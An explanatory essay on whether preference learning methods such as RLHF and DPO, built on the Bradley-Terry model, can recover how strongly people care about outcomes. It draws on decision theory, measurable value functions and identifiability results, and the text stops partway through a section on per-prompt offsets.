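# Can preference learning recover how strongly people care, not just what they prefer?

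## What is the difference between ranking outcomes and knowing how much they matter?

Preference learning trains AI systems on human judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one". Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what makes an answer good, which covers much of what people ask of a chatbot. A statistical model turns the judgments into a numerical score for each answer, and training then pushes the system towards answers with high scores. Each judgment records which answer someone preferred, but not whether they found it vastly better or hardly better at all. This omission is often harmless, but it matters when a system has to give up some of one thing to get more of another, or has to act without knowing the outcome.

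### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an AI system must choose between two actions. The safe action always leads to a middling outcome, S. The risky action leads to a good outcome, G, with probability 0.9 and a bad outcome, B, with probability 0.1. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar case. Everyone agrees that G is better than S and that S is better than B.

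To compare the actions, we can put the outcomes on a scale with u(G) = 1 and u(B) = 0. The risky action is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average, and the safe action is worth u(S), so the risky action is right only if u(S) is below 0.9. The agreed order only places u(S) between 0 and 1, which doesn't determine whether it is below 0.9.

Suppose the task is to free up space on a server. G is a clean result in a minute, and S is the same result in an hour by a slower, more careful method. If B means doing the job over and losing two hours, the user might put S about halfway up the scale from B to G, and the system should gamble on the faster method. If B means losing a year of records, the user might put S at 0.99, because the difference between a minute and an hour is tiny compared with that loss, and the system should use the slower method. The right action changes even though the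 ranking stays the same. The gamble is worth taking only when the drop from S to B is less than nine times the step from S up to G, and a ranking doesn't include that ratio.

### Two kinds of scale

An ordinal preference ranks outcomes from best to worst without indicating how far apart they are. Any numbers in the right order represent it equally well, so averages of those numbers mean nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even-odds gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now has the higher average.

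Cardinal utility is a numerical scale on which ratios of differences are meaningful. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit, even though the readings differ. Setting u(G) to 1 and u(B) to 0 fixed the zero and the unit without any knowledge of what anybody wants, but we need that knowledge to find u(S).

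Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to find such values. In the encyclopedia's example, a person likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer this person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the lottery's chance of Cardiff until the person has no preference. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But the method does not allow comparisons between people. Two people who both answer 3/4 may differ enormously in how much they care, since one may love the idea of Cardiff and the other may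 only dislike it less than the other two cities.

All this assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supported this assumption by proving that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, there is a utility scale on which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The scale is unique apart from its zero and unit. Two of the conditions require a complete ranking without cycles. The third, continuity, requires that any outcome ranked between two others be exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The last condition, independence, is the one people argue about. It requires that whatever two gambles have in common make no difference to the choice between them. For example, if someone likes A at least as much as B, they should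 also like a 30% chance of A at least as much as a 30% chance of B, provided both gambles give the same outcome the other 70% of the time.

Many people predictably break this rule. In a version of a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure money. The second choice replaces the 66% chance of $2,400 that both options share with a 66% chance of nothing, which leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many now prefer the chance of $2,500. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be larger than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility scale fits both. Philosophers still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake. Either way, risk utility, the cardinal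 utility whose expected value matches a person's choices between gambles, exists only to the extent that the person respects independence. Even where it exists, it may not match how intensely the person feels.

### From choices to scores

The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a software agent's behaviour and asked which was better. People could also mark the clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped the incomparable pairs. OpenAI later applied the approach to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to rank answers to the same prompt,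 for about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

The process begins with comparisons. A language model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one.

Next, developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to the choices. It supposes that every answer has a score, r, and that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

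P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 to estimate playing strengths, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. The logistic curve σ is the link function, the assumed rule that turns a difference in utility into a probability of choice. Other link functions are possible, and they would produce different scores from the same choices.

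In RLHF the scores come from a reward model. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. To fit it, developers minimize the average of the following quantity over all comparisons, where x is the prompt:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two answers equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points lower. Fitting the model therefore tends to widen the gap between scores where the annotators' choice is easy to predict, and to keep it narrow where similar comparisons had different results. The formula doesn't include how much better the annotator thought the chosen answer was. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that any information about the strength of a preference has to come from how the reward model generalizes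 from one comparison to another.

The zero point of these scores is arbitrary and can differ for each prompt. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes no predicted choice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats all reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. An answer that scores 5 on a cooking question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 3 on a tax question. Only the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, may be meaningful.

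The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise

average of r(x, y) − β × (distance between the policy and its starting point)

Here y is the policy's answer to x. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β controls the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model is unreliable.

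Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability of y) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Solving this for r expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability over its original one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Developers can therefore put the expression straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model on the comparisons themselves:

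loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)])

where π is the policy and π₀ the original model. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It still contains scores, only now they are implicit in the probabilities of the language model. DPO spread quickly among open models from late 2023. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that reinforcement learning has nonetheless kept its lead, and describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that now also includes practice on problems with checkable answers.

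The exact solution also shows how the distances between scores affect the finished system's behaviour. Training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β at 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7 and a gap of 4 by about 55. A policy trained under a penalty spreads its probability over several answers, so each reply is a random draw. The order of the scores would be enough if developers wanted only the top answer to each prompt and could always get it.

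*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three answers whose Bradley-Terry scores are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. The best policy is always to give the top answer. If that policy is unavailable, the remaining choice might be between always giving the middle answer and a mixture that gives the top answer a third of the time and the bottom one otherwise. The mixture has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the middle answer would win slightly more than half of direct comparisons with it. So maximizing the average score and maximizing the chance of winning can favour different policies, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices perfectly. Choosing the mixture is justified only if the top answer really is that much better than the middle one.

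### Trade-offs without a gamble

We also need to know how much better one outcome is than another when nobody is choosing between lotteries. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves its answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate this with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice. Model B does better on the other two prompts, which involve only things like spelling and style. B wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements 0.2, A is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

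They also looked for such trade-offs in practice by tracking 100 held-out examples through a DPO training run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. In DPO every comparison starts at the same loss, because the policy has not yet changed, so a rise means that training shifted the odds towards the answer the annotator had rejected. This does not by itself show that the model now writes worse answers to those prompts, and it is a single run. Still, the run traded a worse fit on some prompts for a better fit on others, and the loss function determined how they were weighted without any data on how much each prompt mattered.

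This is mathematically the same as the safe-versus-risky problem. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a language model has the form of a bet in decision theory, with prompts as the states of the world, which the model does not control, and answers as the outcomes. Preferring one model to another is then like preferring one bet to another. If a developer's preferences over models satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, each answer to each prompt can be assigned a utility so that the preferred model always has the higher expected total. The zero of this scale may differ between prompts, but the unit must be the same, because otherwise the utilities of the medical correction and the spelling correction could not be added.

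Bradley-Terry scores also have an arbitrary zero, but their unit is defined by how often annotators choose the better answer. At a gap of 1, they choose it 73% of the time. RLHF and DPO nevertheless treat the gaps as amounts of value that they can weigh against each other across prompts. A gap of 4 may mean that people care twice as much about the difference as they do about one with a gap of 2, or only that the difference is easier to see, as when nearly everyone rejects an answer because of an obvious typo. Nobody can tell from the fitted scores alone whether a larger gap reflects stronger feeling or an easier judgment.

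## Is strength of feeling the same thing as utility under risk?

"Strength of preference" can mean three things. The first is felt value: a person may feel that the step from a bad answer to a decent one is bigger than the step from decent to excellent. The second is risk utility, which comes from the gambles a person will accept, as with the three holiday cities. The third is consistency of choice, which is how reliably someone picks A when repeatedly offered A or B. Consistency sets the unit of Bradley-Terry scores.

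Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had an example in which how consistently someone chooses one thing over another doesn't measure how much more they value it. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancy bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. Yet he takes the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If his chance of choosing one thing over another measured how much more he valued it, two tiny differences would have to add up to a large one. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, conclude that choice frequencies do not measure differences in preference. The relation between strength of feeling and utility under risk is harder to settle, and economists have argued about it since the 1940s.

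### Measuring felt value without gambles

Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes a method of measuring strength of preference that involves no risk. Someone who prefers $100 to $0 names the amount x for which their preference for $100 over x is exactly as strong as their preference for x over $0. If they answer $40, then $40 gets a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100. Repeating the question between $0 and $40, and between $40 and $100, gives more points on a curve of value against money. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, call such a curve a measurable value function and write it as v to distinguish it from the risk utility u.

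All the data here are comparisons of steps: is the step from B up to A at least as large as the step from D up to C? We want a scale on which the answer is yes exactly when

v(A) − v(B) ≥ v(C) − v(D)

Such a scale exists only if the person's answers are consistent. The person must be able to compare any two steps, and the comparisons must not form a cycle. If moving from B to A is a larger gain than moving from D to C, then moving from A back to B must be a larger loss than moving from C back to D. If two consecutive steps are each at least as large as their counterparts in another consecutive pair, the first pair combined must be at least as large as the second. No step may be infinitely larger than another.

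These conditions still don't fix the ratios between steps if there are too few outcomes. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give an example with three outcomes. The values 0, 1 and 3 put all the steps in the same order as the values 0, 1 and 4, but the upper step is twice the lower one in the first case and three times the lower one in the second. With a finer range of outcomes, such as amounts of money, there is always an outcome at the felt midpoint between two others, and v becomes unique apart from its zero and unit.

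It is hard to get meaningful answers about strength of preference, though few people object to the mathematics. In 1952 Maurice Allais asked people whether their preference for inheriting 400 million rather than 200 million would be stronger than their preference for inheriting 300 million rather than 100 million. The economist Mark Machina later said he would respond by asking what the question meant. One alternative is to see how much money someone would pay for each improvement, but this works only if the value of the money doesn't depend on what else the person has. Another is to offer swaps. In 1955 Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife who owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and who can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She compares the two changes by making an actual choice, with no gamble involved. Baccelli and Mongin think this is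 the best way to base felt differences on choices, but ten years after proposing it Suppes knew of no experiment that had tried it.

### The dispute over von Neumann and Morgenstern

Gambles looked like an easier route. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of W or Z to an even chance of X or Y. Under expected utility, u(W) + u(Z) is then greater than u(X) + u(Y), which we can rearrange as

u(W) − u(X) > u(Y) − u(Z)

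Many economists read this as showing that the person prefers W to X more strongly than Y to Z. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that the rearrangement is only algebra. Nobody asked the person to compare strengths of preference, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern only the ranking of gambles. For the same reason, William Baumol described risk utility in 1958 as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". In a passage quoted on Econlib, he called it "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense. Its differences have fixed ratios only because we choose to score a gamble by its average utility. If all the averages are positive, squaring them leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

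Daniel Ellsberg had also refused to equate the two scales in 1954. According to Dyer and Sarin, he and Fishburn did so because the conditions for measuring felt value don't involve risk. Judging the size of the step from one outcome to another is different from judging a gamble, and neither theory requires the two judgments to match.

John Harsanyi disagreed. He held that someone's preferences between gambles should depend only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes, with no separate attitude to risk. Daniel Bernoulli had assumed this in 1738 when he evaluated gambles by their average felt value. One defence of this view is that people who accept expected utility have no good reason for their two scales to differ. Misjudging probabilities is a mistake, and we could count any unpleasantness of gambling itself as part of the outcome. The strongest reply is that someone may care about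 the spread of felt value as well as its average, and would accept a lower average to avoid a very bad result. Expected utility allows this if u can differ from v.

Allais argued that if a risk utility existed, it had to coincide with felt value. He used this against expected utility, because it would leave no room for concern about the spread of outcomes. Bouyssou and Vansnick proved that the two need not coincide mathematically. Where every gamble has a sure equivalent, the two scales coincide if and only if the sure equivalent of a 50-50 gamble is always the felt midpoint of its two outcomes. If it is, the scales agree at the halfway point, then by the same argument at the quarters, the eighths, and so on until no gap remains. Neither scale's set of conditions implies this midpoint rule. Harsanyi's view is therefore an extra principle about how people ought to gamble, which one can accept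 or reject along with the rest of expected utility.

Strength of feeling and utility under risk are still formally connected. Wakker (1984) proved in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility* that expected utility describes a person's bets on money exactly when their appreciation of money is cardinal and doesn't depend on which state of the world comes about. But we infer this appreciation from the bets, so it need not match what the person would report feeling.

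### Relative risk aversion

Dyer and Sarin kept both scales and measured the relation between them. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble offers four oranges on average, so economists would normally call this person risk-averse. But suppose going from no oranges to three feels exactly as good as going from three to eight. Then three oranges are the felt midpoint, and the person's dislike of the gamble comes entirely from caring less about each additional orange. Dyer and Sarin call this person relatively risk-neutral. Someone is relatively risk-averse if they would accept less than the felt midpoint in place of an even gamble.

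In general, the usual measure of risk aversion for a quantity x is −u″(x)/u′(x), which is larger the more sharply u bends. Applying the same formula to v measures how fast felt value levels off. The two are related by

risk aversion in x = levelling off of v + v′(x) × relative risk aversion

where relative risk aversion is the bend in u when we plot it against v instead of x. The parts can cancel. If v is the square root of an amount of money and u = v², then u is just the amount of money. This person judges gambles by their average payout and looks neutral to risk, but is relatively risk-seeking, because extra money feels less and less valuable to them.

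Here is a case that goes the other way. Suppose three outcomes have felt values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the person's risk utility is

u = 1 − (1 − v)²

The worst and best outcomes keep their values of 0 and 1, but the middle one gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If this person is offered a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a 70% chance of the best outcome, with the worst one otherwise, they refuse the gamble because its expected risk utility is 0.70, which is less than 0.75. A system that had only the felt values would compare 0.70 with 0.50 and take the gamble on their behalf. It would make the same mistake at any chance of the best outcome between 50% and 75%.

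If we knew the curve that turns v into u, we could work out u from felt values alone. Dyer and Sarin suggested learning the curve from outcomes for which people can easily imagine gambles, such as the cost of a car, and then applying it to others, such as the car's appearance. This works only if a person's relative risk attitude is the same for both, which they offered as a conjecture to test. Suppose that whenever every outcome of a gamble improves by the same felt amount, the gamble's sure equivalent improves by that amount too. Then the curve must be either a straight line or an exponential. Bouyssou and Vansnick report that when Roman Krzysztofowicz checked this in 1983, an exponential fitted in many cases.

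### Do the two scales agree in practice?

Most early experiments found large differences between a person's felt values and their risk utilities. But Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville noticed in 1983 that these differences were no larger than those between two sets of risk utilities estimated from different kinds of gamble. So part of the difference seemed to come from how researchers were calculating risk utility.

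Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, tested this with 50 economics students in France, three of whom they excluded for erratic answers. The students first compared two hypothetical gambles. One paid 5,000 francs with probability 1/3 and 2,000 francs otherwise. The other paid an unknown amount with probability 1/3 and 1,000 francs otherwise. The researchers adjusted the unknown amount until the student was indifferent, put that amount in place of the 5,000 francs, and repeated the process until they had six steps. If a student gives the 1/3 chance a weight of w, each indifference means that

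w × [u(new amount) − u(previous amount)] = (1 − w) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)]

The right-hand side is the same every time, so all six steps are equal in utility, even if the student treats 1/3 as some other probability.

The students then built a second ladder without gambles. Starting from the same first step, they judged which amount would make the next step feel equally large, and continued to the top. The average amounts in francs were:

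| Utility | From gambles | From felt steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 0.50 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 0.67 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 0.83 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1.00 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant (p-values ran from 0.12 to 0.21).

The students might have given similar answers only because the two tasks were similar, so the researchers gave 34 of them a different task. These students stated the sure amount that was worth as much to them as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of the top amount on their gamble ladder and 5,000 francs otherwise. Under expected utility, this sure amount has a utility of 0.67, so it should have been about 18,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. But earlier studies had found that people treat a 2/3 chance as if it were about 0.51. Prospect theory, which describes how people choose, allows for this distortion.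 With that correction, the sure amount has a utility of 0.51, which corresponds to about 14,244 francs, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. People on average treat a 1/3 chance about right, so gambles with that chance needed no correction, and the sure amounts for them also matched the ladders.

This is decent evidence that the scales are close on average, at least for gains of money, but it doesn't show that they are identical. The felt steps gave a higher amount in every row, by 12% at the top, which the researchers attributed to students giving too much weight to the first step. Answers also varied so much between students that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Because only the averages agree, some students' felt values may have been well above their risk utilities and others' well below. The researchers' analyses of individual students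 were too noisy to show whether this happened.

After the correction, the students' felt values matched their utilities, but they did not maximize expected utility, because they gave a 2/3 chance a weight of only 0.51. If this weighting is an error, a system acting for them should use the true probabilities with their felt values, as Harsanyi recommended. If it reflects caution that they would endorse, the system needs a risk utility that differs from felt value. The weighting is strong enough to matter. Under it, someone with felt values of 0, 0.5 and 1 for three outcomes and no relative risk aversion would be almost indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a 2/3 chance of the best one, with the worst one otherwise.

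### Which one does a system need?

Consistency of choice is enough to predict which answer an annotator will pick. But a system that acts under risk needs risk utility. It can substitute felt value only if the person is risk-neutral with respect to felt value, or if the system knows how to convert one scale into the other.

How to weigh prompts against each other depends on the developer's goal. Whitfill and Slocum treat models as bets, so their utilities are the risk utilities of whoever is choosing between models. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a developer can either improve the answer to the first from worst to middle or improve the answer to the second from middle to best. With the values in the example above, the two improvements feel equally large, but in risk utility the first is worth 0.75 and the second 0.25. A developer with that attitude to risk should therefore fix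 the worst answer first, while one who wants the most total felt improvement has no reason to prefer either.

Comparing people takes a further assumption, whether their values are measured by felt steps or by gambles. Multiplying all of one person's values by ten changes none of their answers but gives them ten times the weight in a total. Keeney found in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* that building a group's utility from its members' risk utilities requires explicit comparisons of preferences between people. A common solution is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, but this treats someone with a mild interest in the result as having as much at stake as someone whose life depends on it. A developer who adds up people's values also has to choose between felt values and risk utilities. Dyer and Sarin showed that a group can both rank sure outcomes by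 adding felt values and rank gambles by adding risk utilities only if every member is relatively risk-neutral.

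## What can choices between pairs reveal in principle?

Developers usually collect only one judgment of each pair of answers. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a single judgment can't show how often people would pick the better answer if they were asked again. But more data might not be enough to measure strength of preference. A quantity is identified if unlimited judgments of every pair of outcomes would determine it uniquely. If several values would fit those judgments equally well, we can't find the right one with a larger dataset or a better reward model. We need a further assumption or a different kind of question.

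### Perfect judgment reveals only the order

Suppose first that people always pick the better outcome. Each pair then shows only which outcome is better, and asking again adds nothing. Even if we know how three outcomes rank, we can't say whether the middle one is worth more than a gamble between the other two, as with the safe and risky actions. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use such a case in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* to prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine even from perfect comparisons.

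In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem for systems that take many steps and earn a reward at each one. They asked which changes to the rewards would leave the data unchanged. With noiseless comparisons, a change can go undetected only if it keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero (rewards for impossible steps can be anything). In some environments, every such change goes undetected.

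In other environments, noiseless comparisons determine everything about the rewards except their unit. This is possible because a person who compares two courses of action is comparing sums of rewards. If later steps are not discounted, someone who prefers an excellent step followed by a worthless step over two decent steps must value the excellent step more than twice as much as a decent one. An annotator who compares two whole answers gives no such information.

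Comparisons between lotteries reveal more. Skalse and colleagues showed that they determine the total reward of every course of action, except for the scale's zero point and unit, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would lead us to expect. If people rank lotteries by their expected total reward, the recovered reward is their risk utility. This doesn't establish whether people can answer such questions reliably in practice.

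### Why mistakes help

A perfect balance tips the same way whether one parcel is heavier by a gram or by a kilogram, so it shows only which parcel is heavier. A shaky balance tips the wrong way almost half the time when the difference is a gram, and hardly ever when it is a kilogram. If we know how shaky it is, we can work out the difference by weighing the parcels repeatedly and counting how often it tips each way.

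The Bradley-Terry model treats human judgment like the shaky balance. If p is the chance of choosing A over B, we can turn the logistic formula around to get

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of noise, which they call Boltzmann noise, reveals cardinal information. If people compare all possible stretches of behaviour, including an empty one, the choice rates determine the reward of every possible step. If they compare only complete courses of action, the zero point of the reward scale remains undetermined. In both cases, the noisy data determine more about the reward than noiseless data would. A developer who kept only the majority verdict from repeated votes would discard this extra information.

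The unit is fixed here only because the model assumes how reliable the judge is. What we can learn about distances also depends on the type of mistake the judge makes. Someone who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the options, picks the better outcome 90% of the time in every pair, so we learn as little about distances as we would from a perfect judge.

If we know the link function, comparisons can be enough to find the best policy. Wang and colleagues proved this with a method in which people compare a new course of behaviour with a fixed reference many times. The method converts the share of wins into a reward gap by inverting the link function, then passes the gap to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It requests comparisons only when the reward functions that still fit people's earlier answers give different values for the gap. Provided that the true reward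 function is among the candidates and the link function never goes flat, the algorithm gets as close to the best policy as we like. It needs no more trials in the environment than it would if it received the rewards directly.

The largest differences in value are the hardest to measure from comparisons. Wang and colleagues' bound on how many comparisons people need to make grows with the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 at a gap of 0, about 0.007 at a gap of 5 and less than 0.00005 at a gap of 10. Telling a gap of 5 from a gap of 10 requires distinguishing a choice rate of 99.3% from one of 99.995%.

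### The link function supplies the distances

Most preference learning methods assume a known link function, as *Sign-SZPO* (2025) points out. Suppose people choose a middle outcome over the worst one 73.1% of the time, the best over the middle one 88.1% of the time, and the best over the worst 95.3% of the time. With the logistic link, these rates give utility gaps of 1, 2 and 3, so we can set the utilities at 0, 1 and 3.

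Now suppose instead that the chance of choosing an outcome is proportional to its utility:

P(A chosen over B) = u(A) / (u(A) + u(B))

Utilities of 1, 2.72 and 20.1 then fit the same rates equally well. For example, 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) is 73.1%. But the two scales disagree about a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst:

| | Logistic link | Choice proportional to utility |
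|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0 | 1 |
| Middle outcome | 1 | 2.72 |
| Best outcome | 3 | 20.1 |
| Value of the gamble | 0.6 | 4.82 |
| Gamble or middle outcome? | Middle outcome | Gamble |

On the first scale, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the best outcome is above 33%, while on the second the threshold is 9%. More data wouldn't help us choose between the scales, because both already predict every choice rate exactly.

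Fang and colleagues present the two formulas as two ways of writing the Bradley-Terry model. The numbers in the second column are the exponentials of those in the first. Statisticians usually call the first set utilities and the second strengths, but we can't tell from the names or the choices which set, if either, a person would average when deciding whether to gamble.

The second formula uses ratios of utility, whereas a link function is supposed to use differences. But with three outcomes, a rule based on differences can produce the second scale too. It only has to give 73.1% at a gap of 1.72, 88.1% at 17.4 and 95.3% at 19.1. The curve would have an odd shape, but it always rises, and no choice among these three outcomes counts against it.

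Wang and colleagues used a less extreme pair of curves to prove that the best policy can be impossible to determine even when only two link functions are possible. Their choice rates are 70%, 80% and 90.3%. The logistic link puts the middle outcome 62% of the way from the worst to the best, and their other link puts it 60% of the way. Choosing a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst over the middle outcome is therefore a mistake under the logistic link but correct under the other. (The printed proof reverses the two chances.) The disagreement here is small, so a wrong link function does not always lead to badly wrong decisions.

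### From Thurstone to Debreu

The idea of measuring how far apart two things are by how often people confuse them comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) traces the idea to Gustav Fechner in the nineteenth century and quotes an old rule of the field, that "equally often noticed differences are equal" unless people always or never notice them.

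In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone turned the idea into a general model of comparison. In the model's simplest form, each item makes an impression whose strength varies between occasions, following a bell curve, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression on that occasion. The link function is then the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one.

Choices can help us decide between these two curves, because the rates for two neighbouring steps predict the rate for both steps combined. Rates of 73.1% and 88.1% predict a combined rate of 95.3% under the logistic link and 96.4% under Thurstone's. Telling these apart would take more than a thousand repetitions of the combined comparison, even if we knew the first two rates exactly. The curves differ more at the extremes. If we take the gap that produces a 73.1% choice rate as the unit, a rate of 99.9% means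 a gap of 6.9 under the logistic link and 5.0 under Thurstone's.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) that we don't always have to assume a particular curve. His theorem gives conditions under which there is a utility scale such that

P(A over B) ≥ P(C over D) exactly when u(A) − u(B) ≥ u(C) − u(D)

The choice rates rank the steps between outcomes by size. In Fishburn's method of measuring felt value, people ranked these steps directly. Other ways of ranking them can also work. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by strength is enough to identify utility except for its zero and unit. Debreu's scale is also unique except for its zero and unit, and once we have it, we can plot the choice rates against the gaps on the scale and read off the link function.

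Davidson and Marschak list the conditions. Every choice must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and people must always choose one option or the other. The set of outcomes must have no jumps. For example, if B beats A more than 70% of the time and C beats A less than 70% of the time, some other outcome must beat A exactly 70% of the time. The chance of choosing A over C must depend continuously on the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. Finally, what they call the quadruple condition requires that if A beats B at least as often as C beats D, then A beats C at least as often as B beats D.

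Three outcomes left so much freedom because they don't meet the requirement of no jumps. The table shows that people confuse the middle outcome with the worst more often than with the best, which tells us only that it is somewhere in the lower half of the scale. With a fine range of outcomes in between, we could compare many small steps with each other, and this freedom would disappear.

The rule that no choice be certain is harder to satisfy. People always prefer six cents to five, and a fortune to nothing. Both choice rates are 100%, so the formula would make the two steps equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They suggested leaving such pairs out, but had not worked out how the other conditions would have to change. We could still measure a large gap by adding up small ones if there is a chain of outcomes in which people sometimes confuse each with the next. For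 a medical answer, this would mean finding a series of answers that goes gradually from correct to dangerous.

The quadruple condition fails when some options are easier to compare than others. Suppose Savage's boy, who wavers between a pony and either of two bicycles, is also offered a pony with a saddle. He chooses the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one 99% of the time, and the saddled pony over the ordinary bicycle 60% of the time. The quadruple condition then implies that he chooses the fancy bicycle over the saddled pony at least half the time. But he may well choose the saddled pony slightly more often, because the 99% reflects how easy it is to compare two bicycles as well as how much he values them.

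Even if people meet all the theorem's conditions, the scale it gives may be wrong for gambles. For example, if people's chance of choosing an outcome were proportional to its utility, they would meet every condition, but the theorem would give the logarithms of their utilities. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility scale relatively cardinal if it is unique only for a chosen form of representation. The scale from choice rates is relatively cardinal because it is unique only if we require equal rates to mean equal differences in utility.

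Davidson and Marschak described how to check whether the same scale also works for risk by including gambles among the options. If the scale does work for risk, an even gamble between A and B lies halfway between them, so people should choose A over the gamble as often as they choose the gamble over B. We can't run this check using only choices between guaranteed outcomes.

### Offsets and scales that differ between prompts

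Some of the things that choices can't determine make no difference to a language model, such as where zero lies on each prompt's scale of scores. Suppose a good answer scores 2 and a bad one 0 on the first prompt, and the scores are 1 and 0 on the second. A policy that gives the good answer only on the first prompt totals 2, and one that gives it only on the second totals 1. Adding 100 to both scores on the second prompt raises the totals to 102 and 101, so the first policy is still ahead by 1.

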